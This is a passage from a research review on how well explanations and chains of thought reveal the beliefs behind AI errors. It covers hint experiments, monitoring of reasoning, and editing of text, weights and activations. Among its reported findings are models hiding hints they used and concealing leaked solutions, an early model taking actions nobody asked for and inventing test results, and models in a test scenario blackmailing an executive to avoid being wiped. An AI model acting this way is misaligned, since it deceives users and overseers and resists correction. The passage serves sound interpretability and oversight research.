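Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models with Rationality*, tried to do without the teacher. Their system, REFLEX, also uses Entailer to generate premises that support each possible answer, then premises that support those premises, and so on. It adds the negation of every statement and records the model's confidence in each statement and each inference. The resulting graph has more than 350 nodes for a typical question.

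The graph usually contains contradictions. On a question about what happens when someone heats ice, the model labelled it true that heating ice melts it, that melting ice results in a puddle, and that a puddle must therefore follow. Yet it labelled false the statement that heating ice will leave a puddle. To remove such conflicts, REFLEX uses a solver that can reverse beliefs or break rules, each with a penalty equal to the model's confidence in that belief or rule. The solver finds the set of changes with the lowest total penalty. Here it reversed the belief about the puddle, which gave the right answer.

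On three sets of questions, REFLEX raised consistency from between 86% and 88% to about 96%, removing about two-thirds or more of the contradictions. (Consistency is how often the system accepts an inference's conclusion when it accepts the premises.) But accuracy hardly changed, going from 79.4% to 79.9%, from 74.0% to 75.0%, and from 80.2% to 80.0%. The accuracy figures cover only final answers, so they don't reflect any corrections REFLEX made to supporting beliefs.

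Reiter's theory of diagnosis suggests why, since a conflict alone doesn't show which belief is false. REFLEX uses the model's confidence to decide, which works only if the model is less confident in its false beliefs than in its true ones. In one failure, the model had high confidence in two false beliefs, that river deltas are reservoirs and that reservoirs can always provide fresh water. It had less confidence in the true belief that a river delta is not a reservoir that can always provide fresh water. REFLEX therefore kept the two false beliefs and reversed the true one.

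Kassner and colleagues examined 50 wrong answers and attributed about 30% to false beliefs that REFLEX had failed to correct, and about another 30% to missing rules. For example, REFLEX concluded that a human cannot survive the loss of a lung because it never generated the rule that a person with two lungs can live without one, and checking for consistency could not have supplied that rule.

### Letting users edit the explanation

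A controlled study by Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, compared correcting a program through its explanations with the ordinary method of supplying right answers. The researchers asked 77 people without much programming experience to improve a program that sorted messages into a hockey folder and a baseball folder. The program had learned from only ten messages. It chose a folder based on the words in the message and the number of messages already in each folder.

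Forty participants could see and edit these reasons. If the program treated the word "stanley" as evidence of hockey, for example, they could strengthen, weaken or delete that belief. They could also add words of their own. The other 37 participants saw no explanations and could only move messages into the right folder.

After 30 minutes, the programs that users had corrected through explanations scored 0.85 on average, against 0.77 for the others, on a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1. Each action by these users also improved the program about twice as much as an action by the other users. But the users without explanations had labelled 182 messages each, compared with 47 for those with explanations. When the researchers retrained the programs on every word in the labelled messages, instead of a short list of words, the group without explanations scored higher, 0.94 to 0.87. Where right answers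 are easy to supply, it may not be worth finding out which belief is wrong.

The study can't show how much the explanations themselves helped, because the same participants also got the tools for editing words. On average they added 34.5 words and deleted 8.2, which shows that they saw more need to add words than to remove them. The program started with only ten words and was bound to lack many useful ones, so this ratio shouldn't be taken as typical. The participants also overlooked part of the explanation. It stated that folder size affected the predictions, but most of them couldn't answer a single question about this correctly.

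Image classifiers with a concept bottleneck work similarly. They score a set of named concepts, then choose a label from those scores. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) gives the clearest example among these systems of locating a mistaken belief. A classifier labelled a picture "barbershop" because it had given a high score to "a sign that says barbershop", although the picture showed no such sign. Deleting that concept corrected the label.

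This was a single illustration, and the larger tests are less clear. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that adding one concept raised accuracy by 12 to 14 percentage points on the classes the classifier most often got wrong. But the concept came from the correct class, so the missing item again came from the answer key. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) found that when a language model had written the concepts, replacing the classifier's scores with the true values lowered accuracy. Replacing them with the classifier's own yes-or-no judgements lowered it by a similar amount, which suggests that the harm came from overwriting the scores. A score labelled "has knees" may carry other information that the classifier uses, in which case the stated reason isn't quite the belief that produced the answer, even though it has the right name.

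### Arguments that calculate a recommendation

In much of the recent work on this design, a language model writes arguments for and against a decision and gives each a strength between 0 and 1, and then a fixed formula calculates the result. *ArgLLM-App* (2026) lets users change the strength of an argument or add a new one, but only for yes-or-no decisions. Dejl, Williams and Toni went further in *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (2026) by reusing the same arguments for every case, so that a correction for one case carries over to others.

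Their system, ArgEval, recommends treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. In the version they corrected, each treatment starts at 0.5 and ends at

0.5 + 0.5 × (*S* − *A*),

where *S* is the combined strength of the arguments for it and *A* the combined strength of those against. Arguments combine so that each one closes part of the remaining gap to 1. Two supporting arguments of 0.6 and 0.5, for instance, give *S* = 1 − (0.4 × 0.5) = 0.8. With a single opposing argument of 0.7, the treatment scores 0.55, just above the midpoint. Raising the opposing argument to 0.85 brings the score down to 0.475.

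The researchers picked one patient for whom ArgEval had ranked two unsuitable treatments too highly. The first was a high dose of radiotherapy. The arguments against it were correct, since elderly patients usually do better on a lower dose, but the arguments in favour outweighed them, so the researchers adjusted the arguments' strengths. The second was surgery. ArgEval already had the right arguments against operating, but the language model had not applied them to a tumour in the thalamus, deep in the brain, so the researchers clarified the instructions the model follows when reading a case.

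These two corrections raised the share of acceptable recommendations across all 360 test patients from 80% to 88%. This is the best evidence here that a correction to one case can improve others, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers made the corrections themselves, on a version of ArgEval they had chosen for its middling performance. The test patients were combinations of a few ages, tumour locations and other features, and a third had tumours in the thalamus.

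One fault was in how much weight the arguments carried and the other was in how the model had interpreted the case, so neither was a false statement in the explanation. As with MYCIN, the explanation helped someone who knew the right answer rule out the parts that were working, but the system's reasons did not point to the mistaken belief.

### The price of a readable answer

Systems like these work best when someone can write down the relevant considerations in advance. Davis thought his approach suited tasks with distinct principles that people can state, such as medical or investment advice, but not recognising speech or scenes. In experiments, the later systems mostly chose from a short list of answers, folders or treatments. An agent clearing a disk has no such list, and its mistake may be about something nobody thought to write down.

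Making a system explain its answers can also make it less accurate. Before any teaching, TeachMe did slightly worse than the same model answering directly. ArgEval's results depended heavily on how the researchers set it up. With one of the two language models they tried, its versions scored between 44% and 85% before correction, while the model on its own scored 88%.

Han, Xiong and Ma (2026), in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, found a similar loss of accuracy on six collections of debates, where the task was to predict outcomes such as which side had won. A language model answering directly was right 74% of the time, while an earlier argument-based system, which also lets a formula decide, was right about 65% of the time. The researchers' own version, designed for debates, reached 78%, but part of its advantage came from starting with another model's direct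 estimate of the answer instead of a neutral 0.5. Accuracy fell when they removed that estimate. The arguments can raise or lower the estimate, but they don't explain it, so a false belief behind it would never appear among the stated reasons.

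## Tests of whether language models mention what influenced them

An ordinary language model can base its answer on something its chain of thought never mentions, unlike the systems built to derive their answers from their stated reasons. To measure how often this happens, researchers need cases where they already know what the answer depended on. They usually create these cases by adding a hint to the question.

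### How the hint experiment works

Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023. They biased their prompts, for example by attributing an answer to an authority, and found that models changed their answers without mentioning the bias in their reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) recounts that when the bias favoured a wrong answer, the models still wrote detailed arguments for that answer.

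Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used a typical recent version of the experiment:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask the same question again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a sentence saying that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. Keep the case only if the answer has changed and now matches the hint.
4. Check whether the chain of thought from the second run mentions the hint.

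The mention rate is the share of kept cases in which the chain mentions the hint. If hints change the answers to 30 of 100 questions, and the chain mentions the hint in 12 of those 30, the rate is 12/30, or 40%.

The first run shows what the model answers without the hint. If the model then switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the switch. But models sometimes change their answers for no visible reason, especially on questions they find hard, and a model can hardly be expected to mention a hint that had no effect. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this problem by using only wrong hints and only questions that the model first answered correctly. The questions are also open-ended, so the model is unlikely to arrive at the hinted answer by chance.

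### The results that made the test well known

The most cited figures come from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic. They used six kinds of hint: a professor's or user's opinion, an answer the model had supposedly given earlier, a visual pattern, metadata containing the answer, code from the grading system, and a statement that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. For the group of hints that included unauthorised access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1.

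The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so the models were not omitting it simply to be brief. They also mentioned the hint less often on harder questions. Training Claude to make better use of its reasoning on maths and coding problems raised its mention rate at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

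In a further experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing the wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models learned to do this more than 99% of the time, but in most test settings they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. They often argued for the wrong answer instead. In Anthropic's example, the question is whether red meat, dietary fat, fish or obesity increases cancer risk. A hint points to fish, and the model writes a long case for fish.

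The model wrote that argument because of the hint, and without the hint it might have answered correctly. A reader diagnosing the error from that chain would instead conclude that the model has a false belief about fish and try to correct it.

### Newer models and less settled numbers

Young repeated the experiment on 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions. The average mention rate was 69.7%, much higher than in the earlier study, but individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Model size explained little of this variation. Hints in words changed the answer in roughly a third of all runs that used them, and in about a tenth of all such runs they did so without the chain of thought acknowledging the hint.

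DeepSeek R1 was in both studies, and its rate of acknowledging hints rose from 39% to 74.8%. Young suggests three explanations: the new hints were more explicit, the model may have changed since the first study, and the new judge's criteria for acknowledging a hint were broader.

The choice of judge matters a lot. Young measured the same chains in two ways. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each chain depended on the hint. In the other, a program searched for phrases such as "professor believes", and a panel of three models judged the chains that had none.

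| Kind of hint | Claude Sonnet 4 | Phrase search and panel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model's supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| Professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Grading system | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor's opinion has the highest rate on one measure and the second lowest on the other, probably because many chains mention the professor and then present the answer as the result of independent reasoning. Such a mention is enough disclosure for an engineer who wants a list of possible causes, but not for one who wants the chain to identify the cause.

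It also matters whether the reader looks at the chain of thought or the final answer. A rougher keyword count found mentions of hints in about 87.5% of chains of thought but only 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets this gap as systematic suppression, though final answers are usually short and leave out most of the reasoning.

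A more realistic test gave a similar result for final answers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes coding tasks in which the solution was already in the files, for example in a newer copy of the software. The model used a leaked solution without telling the user 70.1% of the time. The sample was small, and the test covered only the model's final message, so the model may have mentioned the source more often in its reasoning.

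### Whether the test still works

If a model ignores hints, researchers have no cases in which to check whether it mentions their influence. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of the hints more than 85% of the time unless the prompt encouraged it to use them. Anthropic had a similar problem with Claude Opus 4, and its later system cards argued that newer models followed hints too rarely for the test to be very informative.

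But newer models still follow some hints. Dhoot (2026), in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, tested 11 models from six families, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Dhoot measured how often each model followed a simple wrong hint without mentioning it, and how often it chose the same wrong option when there was no hint. The first rate was higher for every model, by 3 to 38 percentage points, and GPT-5.5 had the largest difference. With only 60 questions per model, the smallest differences could easily be due to chance.

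Part of the disagreement disappears when studies measure separately how often a model follows a hint and how often it fails to mention it, as Dhoot recommends. Gemini 3 Flash followed simple hints most often, but its rate of leaving them out was about average. GPT-5.5 followed them only moderately often and was the most likely to leave them out. A low rate of following hints therefore doesn't show that a model's reasoning is complete, and it makes the mention rate hard to estimate because there are few cases to count. If a model follows ten hints and mentions five, its true mention rate could plausibly be anything from about 20% to 80%.

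### When the model has to work out the hint

METR argues that a chain of thought is better understood as a scratchpad than as a report. A model can use a simple hint, such as "the answer is C", without writing anything down, so there is little reason to expect its reasoning to mention the hint. If the model has to work out what a hint means, it will probably do so in the scratchpad, where a reader can see the work.

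To test this, METR wrote 131 hints of varying difficulty and paired them with maths problems that the models had failed in all ten attempts. The problems had whole-number answers and were not multiple choice, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the hint. Some hints gave the answer directly, while others hid it in a sum or in an email about a brainteaser. METR also tested whether the model could work out each hint without a chain of thought.

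Among 21,272 runs in which the model needed its chain of thought, METR found only three where the chain plausibly omitted both the main reasoning steps and any mention of the hint.

That standard is looser than the one in the earlier experiments. In one of METR's invented examples, the hint is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". The chain of thought describes the model dreaming of multiplying 8 by 2, then adds 7 to get 23. This passes because it includes the calculation, even though the dream is made up. An engineer could see how the model got 23 but would be wrong about where the numbers came from.

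METR also asked another model, OpenAI's o3, to judge from the chain of thought whether a hint had been used, without seeing the hint. It recognised 99.3% of the runs that used one and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that didn't. It did about as well on hints simple enough to need no reasoning, which the chains often didn't mention. So a chain can reveal that something is wrong even if it doesn't mention the cause. But recognising that a model used a hint is easier than finding one false belief among many. The researchers also had to use a rather unnatural prompt to make the models use the hints reliably.

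Dhoot's results broadly agree. One of the harder hints gave the correct letter as (X + D) mod 4, counting A as 0. The model had to add 23 and 3 and find the remainder after dividing by 4, which is 2, or C. Models seldom followed such hints without showing the calculation. They may have been unable to work out the hints silently or less inclined to use them, and the experiment doesn't show which. In a follow-up with more kinds of puzzle, models usually showed their work even on hints they could have solved silently.

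If the same holds for mistaken beliefs, a belief that the model reaches through several steps is more likely to appear in its chain of thought than one it can use immediately. For example, an agent that works out from an access log that nobody else has used a folder will probably write down some of that reasoning, while an agent that treats a folder as disposable because it is named `tmp_march` may not mention the name.

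### How an unmentioned hint can work through the reasoning

A model makes many small choices as it reasons, such as which fact to bring up and whether to recheck a doubtful step, and a hint could bias each of them slightly. So even when a chain of thought omits the hint, its arguments may have helped produce the answer rather than been written to justify one already chosen.

Small biases can add up. Suppose a chain of reasoning has eleven independent considerations, each supporting either the right option or the hinted wrong one, and the model chooses whichever gets more support. If each consideration has a 40% chance of supporting the wrong option, the model chooses that option about 25% of the time. If the hint raises that chance to 60%, the model chooses it about 75% of the time. Each sentence in the chain could easily have appeared without the hint, and together the sentences determine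 the answer.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, tested whether hints work through the reasoning in this way. They started with three small models, which failed to mention at least 80% of the hints that changed their answers. Then they combined prompts and chains from different runs and measured *P*, the probability that the model gives to the hinted option:

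- Direct effect = *P*(hint, original chain) − *P*(no hint, original chain)
- Indirect effect = *P*(no hint, hinted chain) − *P*(no hint, original chain)

The model wrote the original chain without the hint and the hinted chain after seeing the hint. A chain that was purely a cover story should have no indirect effect, because adding it to a prompt without the hint would not change the answer. When the hint was the professor's opinion, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three models on all three sets of questions, even though the chains didn't mention the professor. When the hint was metadata that gave the answer, the direct effect was usually larger.

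Zaman and Srivastava conclude that many of these chains are incomplete rather than unfaithful. They also found that models mention more hints when given more attempts. With the professor's opinion, one model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. The other two small models stayed below 50%, and extra attempts barely helped with the other kinds of hint. If the chance were the same on every question and every attempt, a mention rate of only 13% per attempt would produce the first model's result. A reader with only the original explanation therefore usually won't learn what influenced the model, though someone who can rerun it may learn more.

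The study's automatic judge was also poor. Only 36% of the chains it labelled as mentioning the hint did so, and it found only 31% of the chains that mentioned the hint. The researchers reran two of their other tests on chains that contained none of the hint's words, and the findings held.

Because of the indirect effect, a false statement in the chain may influence the answer even though the hint led the model to write it. But correcting that statement may not change the answer, because the hint is still there and the model can find another argument for the same answer. In a chain that Dhoot quotes, Claude Opus 4.8 concludes that the answer is A and then writes, "Let me reconsider the biology to justify D." The biological claims it makes after that are poor evidence of what it believes about biology.

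### Leaving out a hint and leaving out a belief

Hint experiments measure whether a model mentions an influence that researchers added. A model that follows a wrong hint may have a false belief about whom to trust, for instance that the professor is right. Diagnosis more often concerns beliefs about the task, such as that `tmp_march` held only temporary files.

A model has more reason to state a mistaken factual belief than to mention a hint. It doesn't treat the belief as an error, and the belief justifies the action and may be a useful step towards it. A hint does little to show why an answer is right, and admitting to using a leaked answer can look like cheating. (This can't be the whole explanation, since in Young's results models acknowledged unauthorised access more often than a professor's opinion in their chains of thought.) Models may therefore state their factual mistakes much more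 often than the 25% and 39% found for hints.

That wouldn't be enough to make the stated beliefs reliable, since it also matters how often models state beliefs that made no difference. The hint experiment can't measure that rate, because it discards every case where the hint didn't change the answer.

A more direct test would examine the factual claims in the chain of thought. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) does something close to this with school maths problems, where each step can be checked. It tests whether the steps written before a correct answer validly lead to it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* describes cases in which they don't, because the chain contains an error that the model silently corrects. The answer in those cases did not depend on the false statement. To locate the causes of bad actions, researchers would need to make the same check on wrong answers.

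In some of Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos 5.1 had standing instructions to promote conspiracy theories, such as the claim that the moon landing was faked, and it sometimes complied. According to Anthropic, the model recognised in its chain of thought that the claims were false. Someone who read only the reply would try to correct a belief that the model didn't have, and reading the chain of thought would prevent this mistake.

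Anthropic also used a tool that translates a model's activations into ordinary language, mostly on conversations that its monitoring had already flagged. An early version of Mythos 5.1 repeatedly took consequential actions that users hadn't asked for, while the tool's output indicated that the model represented the users as having approved them. If that is accurate, the model falsely believed it had permission but did not state that belief. In another case, the model wrote that one version of a game-playing program "wins decisively" in test runs, although the model had run no tests, and the tool's output described the results as invented. An engineer might have taken the model's claim for an honest mistake. These are selected examples, and the tool's descriptions could be wrong. Anthropic also did not report changing the apparent belief about permission to see whether the model would still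 have acted.

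## Experiments that change a stated reason and watch the answer

Diagnosing a bad action reverses the order of a hint experiment. The engineer starts with a stated belief, such as "`tmp_march` holds only temporary files", and wants to know whether it influenced the action. The obvious test is to change the belief and see whether the model still does the same thing. Researchers have tried this by editing the text of the reasoning, the model's weights and its activations.

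### Inserting a mistake into the text

Lanham, Chen and colleagues ran the best-known early experiment of this kind in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They took a model's chain of thought, had a language model rewrite one sentence to contain a mistake, deleted everything after that sentence, and let the original model continue to a new answer.

In one of their questions, 30% of all Huhulians own at least one TV, and 24% of those own at least four. The model had to find what percentage of all Huhulians own at least four. It multiplied the two figures and correctly chose 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in its reasoning, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%. It used the false figure even though the correct one was still in the question.

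Inserting a mistake changed the answer about 52% of the time on algebra problems, 31% on logic questions and only 7% on the easiest set of school science questions, averaged over the places where the mistake could go. The model got 96% of those science questions right without any reasoning, so it had little need for its written reasoning. Larger and more capable models also tended to depend less on what they had written.

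An unchanged answer has since become harder to interpret, because newer models often notice the inserted mistake. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, interrupted the reasoning of nine open models at five points to insert a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact or irrelevant text. The models usually still reached the right answer. Larger models recovered more reliably, and early interruptions did more damage than late ones. Expressions of doubt such as "wait" were central to the recovery, and some disruptions more than tripled the length of the reasoning, so the models weren't ignoring the text.

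The same researchers found that reasoning models have become much better at locating errors. When asked for the first wrong step in a chain of reasoning, OpenAI's o3 was right 64% to 92% of the time, depending on the task, while the older GPT-4 was right 17% to 62% of the time.

Models may not catch their own mistaken beliefs as easily as they caught the inserted falsehoods. The experiment used only problems that every model had already solved, so an inserted falsehood usually conflicted with one of the model's own beliefs. A mistaken belief that the model really holds has no such conflict to reveal it.

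### Why a deleted belief can come back

Deleting a sentence is also a weaker test than it looks, because the model may have learned the same fact in training. Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and the model writes that Dallas is in Texas and answers Austin. If you delete the sentence about Texas and the model still answers Austin, that doesn't show the sentence made no difference. The fact is still in the model's weights, so the model can write the sentence again a line later or use the fact without writing it.

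An agent can also infer a deleted statement again from the rest of its input. If an engineer deletes the agent's statement that nobody else has written to `tmp_march`, the agent can reach the same conclusion from the access log.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, designed a test that accounts for this. They have the model rewrite its reasoning many times from a chosen sentence onwards. If the same idea reappears later, they have the model rewrite again from there, and repeat this until the idea no longer reappears. The number of attempts this takes is the sentence's *resilience*. They measure the sentence's effect using only versions in which the idea never returned.

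The method builds on *Thought Anchors* (2025), which used the same kind of resampling to find the sentences that guide the rest of a chain of thought. It distinguishes a sentence that sets out a plan from the calculations that follow. The calculations may be necessary for the answer, but the model will do them anyway once the plan is in place.

Macar and colleagues applied their test to a well-known scenario in which a model acting as a company's email assistant learns that an executive named Kyle is about to wipe it, and that he is having an affair. The researchers collected 20 chains of thought from each of four models, all ending in blackmail. Some contained statements like "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which most readers would take to be the motive.

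Removing those statements barely changed the models' decisions. These statements were also the easiest kind of sentence to remove, taking one to four attempts. Sentences that planned the blackmail, for example by proposing to email Kyle about the affair, had a larger effect.

The test shows that *writing the sentence* about survival made little difference. It doesn't rule out that the models had survival as a goal, because a model could have the goal without stating it, and the emails about the wipe were still in its input. Macar and colleagues describe this as a null finding, not definitive evidence. The same caution applies to beliefs, since a sentence can accurately report a belief that drives the action and still have no effect of its own.

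### Corrections in someone else's words

Macar and colleagues also tried to prevent the blackmail by adding sentences that, for example, expressed doubt or raised an ethical consideration. Sentences they wrote themselves or took from other models had little effect on the final decision. Sentences the model itself produced when it resampled from the point of insertion worked much better, and in some cases they eliminated the blackmail.

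The borrowed sentences often seemed out of place, and the model ignored or quickly overrode them. In the blackmail scenario, about 25% of the handwritten sentences had no visible effect even on the next few lines, compared with 11% of the model's own.

An engineer who tests a belief by editing it could misread the result. They might insert "this folder may contain survey data" into the agent's reasoning, see the agent delete the folder anyway, and decide that its belief about the contents was irrelevant. But the agent may have ignored the sentence because it would never have written it.

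Sometimes no single sentence is responsible for the wrong answer, as when a hint influences the reasoning without being mentioned. When Macar and colleagues copied longer and longer portions of this kind of reasoning into a prompt without the hint, the model became gradually more likely to choose the wrong answer, usually without a jump at any one sentence. Models that had seen a hint also wrote "Wait" 30% less often, so part of the problem was that they failed to make some checks.

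In their study of job applications, a model decided whether to interview candidates whose CVs were identical apart from the name and email address. Some of its stated reasons, such as that a candidate was overqualified, clearly affected its decisions, but the name affected which reasons it wrote. On average, differences in the sentences it wrote accounted for 77.5% of the gap in decisions between candidates with Black women's names and those with White men's names. Correcting the stated reason would leave the bias behind it in place, as with an unmentioned hint.

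### Erasing one step from the weights

If a model can restore a deleted belief from its weights, the next thing to try is removing it from the weights. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, developed a way to do this:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its chain of thought and answer.
2. Split the chain into sentences, and treat each one as a step.
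3. Retrain the model briefly so that it becomes less likely to write one of those steps.
4. Ask the altered model the same question, this time without letting it reason in writing.
5. Go back to the original model and repeat with the next step.

The retraining minimises a loss with two parts. The first falls as the model gives the chosen step a lower probability. The second rises if the model's predictions change on four steps taken from other questions, which discourages general damage. The measure of change is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical. The first part counts only content words, such as nouns, verbs and numbers. When the researchers included every word, the model often lost its ability to write out reasoning.

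They then check whether the erasure worked. *Efficacy* is the proportion by which the step's probability fell:

efficacy = (*p*<sub>before</sub> − *p*<sub>after</sub>) / *p*<sub>before</sub>.

If the probability drops from 0.4 to 0.1, the efficacy is 75%. *Specificity* is the share of 20 other questions from the same dataset on which the model's answer stays the same. Across four models and four datasets, average efficacy ranged from 19% to 72% and specificity from 95% to 99.5%. Scores on a broad test of knowledge fell by no more than 0.3 percentage points.

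Two scores describe the effect on the answer. The *hard* score covers the whole chain. It is 1 if erasing at least one step, on its own, changes the answer, and 0 otherwise. The *soft* score covers a single step:

soft score = *p*(original answer, before erasing) − *p*(original answer, after erasing).

A step scores 0.6 if erasing it cuts the probability of the original answer from 0.9 to 0.3. A negative score means erasing the step made the original answer more likely.

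Depending on the model and dataset, erasing a single step was enough to change the answer in 22% to 71% of eligible chains, while inserting a mistake into the text changed it in 16% to 65%. Erasing gave the higher figure in 12 of the 16 model-dataset combinations, which supports the idea that text edits miss some steps that affect the answer.

The models' reasoning often changed along with their answers. When the researchers let the altered models reason in writing again, the new reasoning supported a different option in 67% to 94% of the cases examined, as rated by a judge model.

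### How far to trust the erasure scores

Tutek and colleagues describe the hard score as a lower bound on faithfulness. If the answer doesn't change, the step may not have mattered, but the erasure may also have been too weak, or the model may have had another valid route to the same answer. The combination with the lowest efficacy had the lowest score, 22%, but inserting a mistake changed its answer about 50% of the time. In general, the hard score correlated strongly with efficacy (0.94), so a low score may reflect weak erasure more than unfaithful reasoning.

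The score is a lower bound only if the answers change because the step's content is lost. Erasing one step changed roughly 3% of the answers to *other* questions. A typical chain had about five steps, and the hard score counts a change after any of them. If each erasure had an independent 3% chance of changing the answer by accident, about 14% of chains would pass the test by accident. That is well below most of the reported figures, but it isn't negligible compared with 22%.

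A more serious restriction is that the researchers could use only questions on which the original model gave the same answer with and without written reasoning, because the altered model answers without it. This excludes every case in which the reasoning changed the answer. If an agent would have kept `tmp_march` without written reasoning but deleted it after reasoning, the method couldn't be used to examine that mistake.

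The models were also small by current standards, with at most eight billion parameters, and they answered only multiple-choice questions. The researchers avoided arithmetic because facts are easier to erase.

### What readers think mattered

The same study compared the measured effects with human judgement. Participants saw a question, the model's answer and its chain of thought, and rated from 1 to 5 how well a highlighted step supported the answer. The ratings had a correlation of 0.15 with the soft scores and accounted for about 2% of their variation. Excluding steps whose removal made the model more confident from the analysis raised the correlation to 0.27.

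Part of this gap may come from noise in the soft scores. The participants were also judging plausibility, not looking for the cause of an error. But people trying to explain a bad action read a chain of thought in roughly the same way. An engineer who picks the sentence that seems most responsible may easily pick the wrong one.

### Editing a description of the model's internal state

Researchers can change what a model is using at a particular moment, without retraining it, by editing its activations. Šekrst and Geld (2026) recount an experiment of this kind on the Dallas question in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found a feature inside Claude Haiku 3.5 that represented Texas and became active before the model answered "Austin". When they replaced it with a feature for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This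 is close to an ideal test of an operative belief, since the answer changed to exactly what the new belief implied. But it took a lot of work for a single question, and the researchers had to find the right feature first.

Other researchers use *steering*, adding a fixed set of numbers (a vector) to the model's activations. An early method, ActAdd, calculated the vector by comparing activations on two contrasting prompts. Later methods averaged over many examples with and without some behaviour. Researchers have to find suitable examples for either approach.

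*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) made it possible to specify the change in words. The system consists of two modified copies of the model. The *verbaliser* writes a short description of an activation, and the *reconstructor* tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for how closely the rebuilt activation matches the original. In the finished systems, the rebuilt activations captured 60% to 80% of the variation among activations.

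To intervene, the researchers edit the description and run both versions through the reconstructor. Subtracting one result from the other gives a vector *d* that represents the edit. They then add it to the model's real activation *h*:

*h* → *h* + *α* |*h*| *d* / |*d*|,

where |*h*| is the length of *h* and *α* sets the strength.

In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 was about to end a couplet with "rabbit". When the researchers changed the description to one about a mouse, the model switched to a matching rhyme, such as "mouse" or "house", about half the time.

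Another test comes closer to changing a belief. A user asked the model for a random odd number, but its instructions contained a line of code that rewarded even numbers. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the descriptions and applied the resulting vector at a single point in the instructions. The model then gave odd numbers more often, and a random vector had a smaller effect.

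Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captured what the model believed about its situation. Šekrst and Geld are more cautious, because the vector carries the content of the edit and the model may be responding as it would if it were told in the prompt that even numbers are penalised. The altered state clearly influences the choice, but it could be a belief, a record of the instructions or a tendency towards one kind of output. This distinction matters less under the working definition of a belief as something the model treats as true when it answers and acts, though one would still want evidence that the model acts on the change in other ways.

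The descriptions are not reliable on their own. Training rewards a description for identifying the activation, but Šekrst and Geld point out that a description can do this without correctly explaining what the activation does. The verbaliser also produces false details, such as quotations that aren't in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for recurring themes and check them by other means.

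This approach once helped researchers find a mistaken belief and its source. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to messages written in English. The descriptions suggested that the model had decided, on very weak evidence, that the user's first language was Russian. The researchers suspected that the cause was training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response, and they found such examples in the data.

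### Changing the next step of the reasoning

Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, applied the same technique to Qwen3-1.7B's reasoning about maths problems. This small open model often interrupts its reasoning with paragraphs beginning "Wait" or "Hmm". At each paragraph break, the verbaliser's description ends with a prediction of what comes next. Vitenko replaced that prediction with either one in which the model doubts its work or one in which it carries on, then added the resulting vector once, at low strength.

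The table shows how often the next paragraph then began with an expression of doubt.

| Added at the paragraph break | Before an ordinary paragraph | Before a "Wait" paragraph |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 8.8% | 96.5% |
| Edit predicting doubt | 35.1% | 96.7% |
| Edit predicting continuation | 6.5% | 74.2% |
| Random vector of the same length | 6.5% | 94.1% |

The random vector is an important control because any large enough disturbance might disrupt the model's usual behavior. It had little effect, while each edit pushed the model in the direction its words described. At higher strengths the comparison was no longer informative, because even the control edits suppressed doubt.

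Vitenko then averaged the "carry on" edits from 35 points in one chain of thought and applied the result throughout the model's reasoning. On a standard set of school maths problems, this cut output length by 46% and accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points. On competition problems, accuracy fell by 7 points. One likely reason is that some of the suppressed doubts were useful. At one of the 35 points, the model had calculated an area as 624, although the problem gave it as 288, and its next words were "But the problem says".

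These results are at most suggestive for locating mistaken beliefs. The edits changed what the model was about to do next rather than its beliefs about the problem. The interface also captured only about 30% of the variation in activations on reasoning, compared with 63% on web pages and chats. Vitenko didn't test whether the verbaliser was necessary. Two handwritten sentences, one about checking and one about continuing, might have produced a similar vector.

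### Replacing a false claim with a true one

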